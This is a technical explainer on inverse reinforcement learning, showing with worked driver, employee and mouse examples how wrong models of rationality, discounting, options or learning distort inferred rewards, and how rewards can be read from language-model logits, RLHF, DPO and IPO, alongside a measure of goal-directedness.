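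The maximum-entropy model can give the wrong optimal policy even for an agent that usually takes its best action. Suppose a driver can turn left onto a road that goes directly to the office, or right towards a junction with ten exits that also lead there. Each route on the right has a total reward 1 higher than the left route. With λ = 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational driver turns right on 73 per cent of mornings and uses the ten exits equally often, so each route on the right has a probability of 7.3 per cent and the left route has 27 per cent. Under the maximum-entropy model, a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. The observer therefore infers that each route on the right is worth 1.3 less than the left route, which makes turning left optimal under the inferred reward.

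A wrong temperature is harmless only if the error is the same everywhere. Suppose a driver is alert at one junction, where her temperature is 0.5, and tired at another, where it is 2. At each junction, the reward for one exit is 1 higher than for the other. She takes the better exit 88 per cent of the time when alert and 62 per cent when tired. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 throughout infers reward differences of 2 and 0.5. The observer still identifies the better exit at each junction, but wrongly concludes that a mistake at the first is four times as bad as a mistake at the second.

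The theorems for the two softmax models exclude policies with zero probabilities. Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible algorithms would treat a zero as a small positive probability, so the restriction could be dropped. This is plausible if we only want the best action under the Boltzmann-rational model, because the best action is the same however small that probability is. But the choice of probability can change the ranking of other policies. In the driver example, different clipping floors put the plans in different orders.

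### Wrong temperatures in Bayesian and active methods

A wrong temperature just rescales the reward when nothing else determines its scale, but in Bayesian IRL the prior does determine it. In our example, the driver took road A on eight of ten mornings and road B on the other two. As before, each road's reward has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but now in fixed units. The table shows the most probable rewards for three values of the rationality coefficient β, which is one divided by the temperature.

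| Assumed β | Gap between A and B | Gap between A and C or D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.59 |

Doubling β would halve every gap if there were no prior, but the prior makes the gaps shrink by different proportions, which can change the ranking of policies. Suppose the driver could toss a coin to decide between A and C. Compared with always taking A, this would lower her expected reward by half the gap between A and C. At β = 1 this loss is 1.08, so the coin is better than always taking B, which loses 1.26. At β = 2 the coin loses 0.80 and B loses 0.70, so B is better. A longer record would make the prior less important for the gap between A and B, but the rewards inferred for C and D would still depend on it as long as the driver never took them.

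Bajgar and colleagues tested their variational method on 100 random grids of 64 squares, using five five-step demonstrations per grid from simulated Boltzmann-rational experts with β = 2. The method's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90 per cent of squares, compared with 52 per cent for the earlier method of Chan and van der Schaar. This is good evidence that the approximation is accurate when experts choose as the method assumes, but it doesn't show that the intervals would be as reliable for the employee, whose behaviour violates that assumption.

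The active method of Villin and colleagues, which chooses the environment for each demonstration, also assumes a known temperature. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to experts who don't follow the model, including those with a different temperature. For these experts, the bound on how much reward the learner loses in other environments has an extra term proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

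For the employee, we can measure this suboptimality in reward plus entropy bonus, the quantity a maximum-entropy agent maximises. The best possible total is −3.69 and she achieves −4.34, a shortfall of 0.66 each week (calculated from the unrounded totals). The guarantee is useful when the expert makes only small mistakes. A large systematic bias adds a large term to it, which more demonstrations of the same kind do not remove.

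### A wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities

Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. This is because shaping cancels out only for the discount factor that the analyst used to construct it. With any other discount factor, the same change to the reward can alter which policy is best.

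Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses between a reward of 10 now and a reward of 13 three steps later. The later reward is worth 0.9³ × 13 = 9.48 now, so at λ = 1 the agent chooses it 37 per cent of the time. An observer who knows that the immediate reward is 10 but assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would infer from these choices that the later reward is 9.77. The observer would therefore conclude that the agent slightly prefers the first reward even without a delay. If both rewards were available immediately, the agent would choose the reward of 13 on 95 per cent of occasions, while the observer would predict 44 per cent.

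Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising because researchers tend to choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it is often hard to tell from a policy which discount factor the agent used.

The same theorem covers wrong transition probabilities, so we can also use it to study agents with false beliefs. In the commuter example, the tunnel led to a clear road worth −10 with probability 0.7 and to a queue worth −30 with probability 0.3. If the driver has these probabilities the wrong way round, she expects an average of −24 beyond the tunnel instead of −16. An observer who uses the true probabilities mistakes her false belief about traffic for a dislike of the tunnel, and infers an immediate reward for taking it that is too low by 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

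These results are about exact equivalence. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies, but they don't analyse that case in the 2023 paper. Restricting the possible rewards can also help. For example, if a single transition carries all the reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is optimal, so getting it wrong does no harm by the weaker standard.

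### Small departures from the model

No model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this by measuring the distance between reward functions instead of only classifying them as equivalent or not.

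A useful distance between rewards should ignore shaping and scale, because neither affects the ranking of policies. For a single decision, we can subtract each reward's average, divide by the square root of the sum of squares, and measure the straight-line distance between the results. This distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor, and 2 if they express exactly opposite preferences.

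Suppose the driver's rewards for roads A to D are 0, −1, −2 and −20, because D floods. At λ = 1 a maximum-entropy driver would practically never take D. This driver follows the model on 99 mornings in 100 and takes D out of habit on the other. The observer infers a reward of −4.2 for D. These rare lapses put the inferred rewards at a distance of 0.39 from the true ones. If she were offered a payment worth 5 to take D, an observer relying on the inferred rewards would advise her to accept, at a true loss of 15. The observer would infer the same −4.2 if the true reward for D were −1,000, so the rarity of the lapses does not limit the error in D's reward.

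The logarithm explains why. If a lapse adds δ to an action's probability p, the log-probability rises by log(1 + δ/p).

| Probability under the model | Error in the log-probability if lapses add 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 2.4 |
| 0.000001 | 6.9 |

If the model's probabilities and the actual ones never fall below some minimum, the error in the log-probability is at most δ divided by that minimum. With a minimum of 0.05, for example, a deviation of 0.01 changes the log-probability by at most 0.2. For a single decision, the inferred reward differences are then nearly right. For a sequence of decisions, the differences in soft Q-value are nearly right, but separating immediate from future reward still requires the correct discount factor and transition probabilities.

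Small departures from the maximum-entropy model therefore distort the inferred reward least when the agent takes every action fairly often, and most when it almost never takes some actions, such as dangerous ones, because a few lapses can then determine the inferred reward.

### Options that the agent does not have

An observer can also be wrong about which actions are available. In the maximum-entropy model, if the observer includes a nonexistent road in a single choice, the inferred relative rewards of the real roads don't change, as long as each road has its own reward. They can change a lot when the roads share features.

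Suppose a lorry driver can take a road of 20 minutes or one of 30 minutes, and she takes the shorter one four times out of five. With λ = 1, these choices imply a reward of −0.14 per minute, so she dislikes spending time on the road. The observer wrongly assumes that she could also have taken two faster roads, of 5 and 10 minutes, whose weight limits exclude her lorry. Her average journey is 22 minutes, while an indifferent driver who used all four roads equally would average 16.25. To match her average, the observer has to infer a positive reward of about 0.06 per minute, which makes her appear to enjoy time on the road.

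Errors of this kind are called choice-set misspecification, and according to Skalse and Abate they can be catastrophic. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied them in experiments where a simulated person crosses a 20 by 20 grid containing lava to reach a goal. The value of the goal is fixed, and a robot infers from her path how much she values staying alive and avoiding lava. She picks the best path from one set of options, but the robot assumes she chose from a different set.

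The damage depends on how the person's set of options overlaps with the robot's. If both sets contain the truly best path, swapping the sets reverses the effect, so these errors can help as well as harm. More serious errors occur when the best path is missing from the person's set but present in the robot's. If the robot's set contains all of her options, the path she chooses is at least better than her other options, which limits the damage. But if the sets only partly overlap, she may choose the worst path in the robot's set, in which case the robot concludes, for example, that she likes walking through lava.

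### An agent that is still learning

Someone new to a city tries several roads to find out which is fastest. Her choices depend on her current estimates of their speeds and on how uncertain she is about those estimates. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover such estimates from choices alone in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs.

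Their reference learner gives option a the probability

v((estimated payoff of a − κ) / uncertainty about a)

where v is a fixed S-shaped curve and κ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. This approximates Thompson sampling, an old method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one. The observer sees the choices but not the payoffs. If the observer knows the learner's initial uncertainty and how noisy the payoffs are, the current uncertainty follows from how often the learner has tried each option. The observer can then apply the inverse of v to each probability and multiply by the uncertainty. The difference between two results is the learner's estimate of how much better one option is than the other, because κ cancels.

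An observer who uses the maximum-entropy model ignores the uncertainty. The calculation below is for two equally uncertain options, where the learner always estimates that A is better by 0.2 and v is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Uncertainty about each option | Probability of A | Gap inferred by maximum entropy, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 1.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 3.76 |

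The learner's preference for A appears to grow twelvefold, but its estimate hasn't changed at all. It has only become more certain.

Petriconi and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered estimates is bounded if the learner's probabilities and estimates are close to those of the reference learner. They tested the method in 100 simulations with four options, whose true average payoffs were 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. In one experiment, the learner made 20,000 choices and kept its probabilities fixed for batches of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices so that the observer could estimate them by counting. Larger batches gave better estimates of the probabilities but made the learner update less often.

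In another experiment, with 2,000 choices, the observer knew the exact probabilities, but the learners used other algorithms or a different curve v from the one the observer assumed. The error from the wrong curve remained moderate.

This robustness applies only to part of the record. The second experiment used only choices where the learner was nearly evenly torn between two options, giving a probability of at least 0.4 both to the option it took and to the one it took most often overall. Such choices become rare as the learner settles on a favourite, and very different estimates then lead to almost the same behaviour. It is also hard to see how an observer could get hundreds of choices from a person whose beliefs stay fixed.

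The method recovers the learner's beliefs, which may be false. Recovering the true payoffs is harder. Petriconi and colleagues cite a result by Guo and colleagues that, for a learner that rarely chooses inferior options, the error in the estimated payoffs of those options shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√(log T) after T choices. This factor is still 0.27 after a million choices.

### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from irrationality

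In the examples so far, the agent had a true reward and a true way of choosing, and the observer was wrong about how it chose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot infer both the reward and the way of choosing from behaviour without further assumptions.

They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. If the employee waits every Monday, the following pairs of planner and reward function all explain this equally well.

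| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action | She enjoys waiting |
| Gives later costs half weight | She cares only about effort and penalties |
| Waits, whatever the reward function is | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for waiting, 0 for filing |

Any reward function is compatible with any policy, since some planner ignores the reward and produces that policy. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because each such pair of planner and reward function can account for their behaviour in all of them. An assistant that doesn't know the reward also can't rule out a large loss by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, for every policy, some reward function makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

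Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any program for a pair becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.

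Given the person's policy, a few extra instructions are enough to build either a planner that always follows it or a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. These absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest available.

Simplicity doesn't even determine whether the person wants something or wants to avoid it. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and have the planner reverse it again, the policy stays the same and the program grows only slightly.

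The argument so far shows that absurd pairs are simple. Preferring simpler pairs will mislead us only if the sensible pair is also more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove. A sensible pair must specify how strong each bias is and when it occurs. They mention an experiment in which people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. We cannot tell from the behaviour alone which part of the price counts as a mistake.

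Complexity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, but they would already have to know which pair is sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can briefly express the few operations in their argument, which seems reasonable.

### What additional assumptions can achieve

The impossibility result applies when the observer allows every conceivable planner. The problem becomes easier if the observer considers only planners with biases from a known family. Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

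Suppose the observer knows that the employee gives later costs a weight b, but knows neither b nor her reward w for waiting on Monday. Her choices on Monday imply that w = 5b − 2.5. If b is 1, she enjoys waiting, with a reward of 2.5, and if b is 0.5, she is indifferent to it. Her choices on Sunday add a second equation, b(1 − w) = 0.5. Together, the equations imply that either b is 0.5 and w is 0, or b is 0.2 and w is −1.5. In the second case, she dislikes waiting but is extremely short-sighted. Raising the penalty to 3 would distinguish the two cases, because she would then wait in 62 per cent of weeks in the first and 75 per cent in the second. These observations are informative only because the observer has assumed that a single fixed weight describes her bias.

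If an observer knows an agent's bias, they can sometimes infer preferences that they could not infer from rational behaviour. If the employee gave later costs full weight, the effort would be the same on both days and would cancel out. The log-odds of waiting would be minus the penalty, and the observer could learn nothing about how unpleasant she finds the form. With b = 0.5, the log-odds are 4 − 0.5 × (4 + 1) = 1.5, and the effort no longer cancels. An observer who knows b and the penalty can work out that the effort is 4, but one who wrongly assumes b = 0.8 would infer an effort of 11.5.

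In 2021, Lawrence Chan and colleagues compared many models from behavioural psychology. Skalse and Abate report that Chan's group found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. This supports efforts to model biases more accurately.

Another approach is to learn the biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by learning the model of behaviour and the reward in two separate steps, but concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties. One way is to observe how people choose on tasks where the reward is already known, then apply the result to tasks where it isn't. This avoids the impossibility result because the known rewards provide information that behaviour alone does not. It assumes that people have the same biases in both kinds of task, which may be false if, for example,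 someone procrastinates over expenses forms but not over dinner.

Some researchers hope to explain biases as the best use of limited thinking time, which would give a principled way to restrict the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. They also object that the approach wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a preference or a mistake. People constantly make such judgements about each other and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. But the agreement is far from complete. In research they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about what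 was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

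## What happens when the observed agent is a trained AI system?

When the observed agent is a neural network, an observer can sometimes read its action probabilities directly instead of having to estimate them by counting choices, as with a person. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe a language model's text generation as a decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition adds that token to the text. The transitions are therefore known exactly, and only the reward is unknown.

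At each step the network outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, so no token has probability zero. The log-policy is a token's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, so an observer who can read the logits can compute it directly, without taking the logarithm of an estimated probability.

Zeros appear again when the observer works from the system's outputs. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, 1,000 samples of the next token leave at least 98 per cent of the vocabulary with a count of zero. Many text generators also use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a set total, such as 95 per cent. Under that rule, road D in the four-roads policy of 0.662, 0.244, 0.090 and 0.0045 would never appear, however many samples the observer collected. Rounding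 can also produce zeros. In a common 16-bit number format, a token whose logit is 18 below the highest gets a probability of exactly zero, although the difference in log-probability is still 18.

A finite log-probability can still be uninformative. If a token never follows a given text in the training data, whether its log-probability there is −18 or −25 may depend mostly on when training stopped, as with the maximum-likelihood rewards for roads C and D.

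### Rewards relative to a starting model

Developers usually train a language model to predict text first, and then train it further to maximise a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is the score from a second network, called a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between responses. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, give the usual objective, which includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write y for a complete response, π_ref for the starting model and R for the reward. For each prompt, training maximises

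Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model from the starting model. Here β is the weight of the penalty and acts like a temperature, unlike the rationality coefficient β used earlier. With a multiplier μ to make the probabilities sum to one, setting the derivatives to zero gives

R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β + μ = 0, and therefore R(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant

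The constant is the same for all responses to a given prompt but can differ between prompts. If the starting model gives every response the same probability, the penalty becomes the ordinary entropy bonus.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and β is 0.1.

| Response | Starting model | Trained model | Log-policy | Reward relative to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0 |
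| Y | 0.39 | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.11 |
| Z | 0.01 | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.30 |

Ranking the responses by log-policy alone puts Z last, because Z is still the least common response. Comparing the trained model with the starting model gives Z the highest reward, because training made Z ten times as likely. An observer who ignores the starting model confuses what was common in the original text with what the later training rewarded.

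If training reached the optimum, the formula recovers the reward differences between responses to the same prompt. It can't compare responses to different prompts, and if β is unknown, it gives the differences only as multiples of β. Rewards for individual tokens are again determined only up to potential shaping. The recovered reward is the one that training used, including its faults. If the reward model favoured long answers, the recovered reward should too, which is useful to an auditor looking for such faults.

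### When training stops short of the optimum

Early stopping can distort the reward differences as well as shrink them. Suppose two good responses have a reward of 1 and starting probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01, and a bad response has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.5. A simple policy-gradient method changes each response's logit in proportion to its probability multiplied by the amount its reward exceeds the average. The three changes are therefore proportional to 0.245, 0.005 and −0.25. After one small step, the formula gives a reward difference between the common good response and the bad one that is almost twice the difference between the rare good response and the bad one, although the true differences are equal.

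Ordinary reinforcement learning has no penalty, so its optimum gives all the probability to the best response, whether that response is better by 1 or by 10. A softmax network never quite reaches this optimum, so the logarithms stay finite, but they keep growing as training continues and don't settle at values that reflect the size of the reward.

Training can also remove more randomness than its objective requires. If two responses have equal rewards and equal starting probabilities, they remain equally likely at the optimum. If training happens to favour one, giving them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the formula with β = 0.1 gives a reward difference of 0.46 instead of zero.

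### Preferences that always go one way

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same formula to train a model without a separate reward model. It assumes that the probability of a person choosing response A over response B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a softmax over two options. Replacing R with β log(π/π_ref) makes the unknown constant cancel, so the developer can fit the policy directly to people's choices.

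If people always choose A, no finite reward difference fits, just as no finite reward explained why the driver never took road C. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues analysed this failure in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). The best fit drives B's probability to zero whatever the value of β, because no finite penalty can offset an infinite reward difference. This can happen even when people wouldn't all choose the same response. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that data sets commonly contain only one pair of responses for each prompt, and a single comparison always goes one way.

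According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also observed that dropping the separate reward model removes an important source of regularisation. A reward model that doesn't fit its data perfectly gives finite scores, which the penalty can balance.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability that a response is preferred, rather than a reward. This probability can't exceed 1, which limits the incentive to keep raising it. For each recorded choice, IPO penalises the squared difference between the change in the chosen response's log-odds and a target of 1/(2β). If people choose A with probability p, the best change in A's log-odds is (2p − 1)/(2β) under IPO and log(p/(1 − p))/β under DPO.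 The table uses β = 0.1.

| Share of choices for A | Change in log-odds under DPO | Change in log-odds under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | infinite | 5 |

When A always wins, the value of 5 comes from the developer's choice of β and contains no information about how much better A is. IPO is a better training objective than DPO in this case, but it doesn't recover the reward difference.

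The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. But *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses, not how far either probability moves from the starting model.

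Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and people compare only A and B. A model that gives almost all its probability to A can meet IPO's target of 5, but so can a second model that gives C a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest between A and B in the same ratio as the first model. An observer who applied the reward formula to the second model would put C's reward 0.37 above A's, although nobody judged C. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that when the data cover only some responses, the divergence from the starting model can be unbounded under IPO.

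### Rewards read from a language model's logits

Li and colleagues argue that text prediction alone already gives a language model a usable reward function. Next-token training chooses logits that make the training text as likely as possible under a softmax. One form of inverse reinforcement learning chooses soft Q-values by the same criterion, so the logits are a solution to that problem. Treating them as soft Q-values, the method subtracts the soft value of the next state to get a reward for each token:

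r(s,a) = logit(s,a) − λ log Σ exp(logit(s′,b)/λ)

where s′ is the text after adding token a, and the sum runs over the possible next tokens b.

Adding the same number to every logit in one context leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes this reward by potential shaping. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy doesn't identify the true reward. *LC-ERD* (2026) nevertheless claims that the network's structure singles out a unique reward, the one with the smallest norm. But choosing the reward with the smallest norm is only a normalisation, like the least-squares rule.

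The ambiguity disappears when the observer compares complete responses to the same prompt. The intermediate soft values cancel, so the total reward is λ times the log-probability of the response, plus a constant. The method therefore scores a response by how likely the model is to write it. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives the same identity for models trained on demonstrations and warns of a length bias. If each extra token has a probability of 0.5, twenty extra tokens lower the log-probability by 13.9, even if they improve the answer.

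How well a text's likelihood indicates its quality depends on who wrote the training data. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the theory assumes the data are near-optimal demonstrations. Li and colleagues show that the error in predicted preferences is at most λ/2 times the response length times the largest error in any token's log-probability. With λ = 1 and 1,000 tokens, the largest log-probability error must be below 0.0002 to guarantee that predicted preferences are within 0.1 of the true ones. A real model is unlikely to achieve this for rare tokens.

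The experiments are therefore more informative than the bound. Li and colleagues used the logits of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to pick the better of two responses on the RM-Bench test.

| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from logits | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Best trained reward model compared | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
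| Asking the same model whether the answer is correct | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

The method needs no preference data, so it is impressive that its average matches that of a trained reward model. But its lead of 0.1 points is negligible, and it does well mainly on chat and safety. Its accuracy on code and on the hard pairs is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The reward also changes with the instructions in the prompt. On a set of academic preferences, accuracy was 77 per cent with instructions written for academic users and 30 per cent with instructions written for entertainment. This helps a developer who wants an adjustable judge, but it means the logits don't contain one fixed reward for the whole system.

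Li and colleagues then used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, and its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. They describe their results as initial. They compared the trained model only with the same model before this training, so the experiment doesn't show how much another reward would have helped. They also warn that training on this reward could reinforce the model's existing errors, since the model may assign a higher probability to a common falsehood than to an unfamiliar truth.

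### Inferring the training reward from outputs

Other researchers try to recover the reward a developer used in training. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes these rewards as opaque and suggests using inverse reinforcement learning to examine them. In experiments, researchers can choose the training reward themselves and compare it with the one they recover.

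Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. To recover the rewards, they used a margin method instead of the maximum-entropy model. This method aims to find a reward that scores non-toxic outputs from the trained model well above toxic outputs from the original model. The recovered rewards classified 84 and 89 per cent of test sentences correctly. When the training to avoid toxic text had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50 per cent.

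These figures are weaker evidence of recovery than they seem, because the method already separated toxic from non-toxic examples when it learned the reward. The learned rewards also varied between training rounds. Eight versions of the reward for the smaller model classified sentences about equally well, but some gave large penalties for toxic text and others gave large rewards for harmless text.

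*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula with a starting model but doesn't need to read any probabilities. It trains a network to identify the trained model's response when shown one response from that model and four from the starting model. The scoring function that does this best is log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, and this sum equals the reward divided by β. The network can score responses that appear in neither sample, but those scores depend on how well it generalises.

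Beigi and colleagues tested the method on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, so the 0.89 in their abstract is the best case. The two rewards agreed on 84 to 88 per cent of pairs. They then trained the starting model again with each recovered reward. When GPT-4 compared the retrained models' answers with those of the originally trained models, the retrained models won 46 to 49 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if the models were equally good.

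Beigi and colleagues also report low divergences between the two sets of models, but the starting models were already close to the trained ones. In one comparison, the starting model's divergence from the trained model was 0.046, and retraining reduced it only to 0.024. The method therefore recovers most of what the judge could notice but leaves about half of the measured difference in probabilities. They accept that many rewards fit the same behaviour and aim for one that explains the change, not necessarily the exact original.

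### Measuring goal-directedness instead

An observer may want to know whether a system pursues a particular goal at all, without estimating a reward for every action. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for this called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. Given a utility function, which plays the role of the reward, they consider the maximum-entropy policy for every level of expected utility that an agent could achieve. In a Markov decision process, these are the soft-optimal policies at every temperature, including negative ones that make bad actions more likely. The score is

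the highest value, over these policies, of the average of log(predicted probability of the action) − log(1 / number of actions)

added up over all decisions. The average uses the observed policy, so it measures how much better the goal predicts the agent's behaviour than random choice does.

In one of their examples, a mouse can go towards a piece of cheese or away from it. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best policy predicts exactly that. The average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random choice, so the score is 0.19. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the best policy has a temperature of zero, but the score is only 0.69. Going away from the cheese then has a log-probability of minus infinity, which has no weight in the average because the mouse never does it.

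The same happens with the driver's ten mornings. If the proposed utilities for roads A to D are 0, −1, −2 and −5, the score is 0.85. If the utilities can take any value, the best fit sends those of C and D to −∞, but the score rises only to 0.89. The score therefore avoids clipping because it does not determine how bad C and D are.

The score also doesn't depend on the scale or sign of the utility function. Doubling every utility changes the best-fitting temperature but not the score, and a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it. For the goal of minimising effort and penalties, the employee who delays her expenses form in 82 per cent of weeks scores 0.22, the same as someone who files on time in 82 per cent of weeks. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance.

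If the goal is unknown, the method can search for the utility function with the highest score, but that function may not be the agent's. In one experiment, an agent on a 4 by 10 grid earned a reward anywhere in a goal area. As the area grew from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence that the agent is pursuing it. The score for the best utility function stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour also fit a reward for those squares alone.

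To calculate the score, an observer must be able to run other policies in the agent's environment, so recorded behaviour alone is not enough. The score also depends on which outcomes the utility function can describe. If it can describe the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions that policy takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore expect little insight from scoring a language model on the text it writes. An observer would need to score it on something the text affects, such as whether a program it writes passes its tests.
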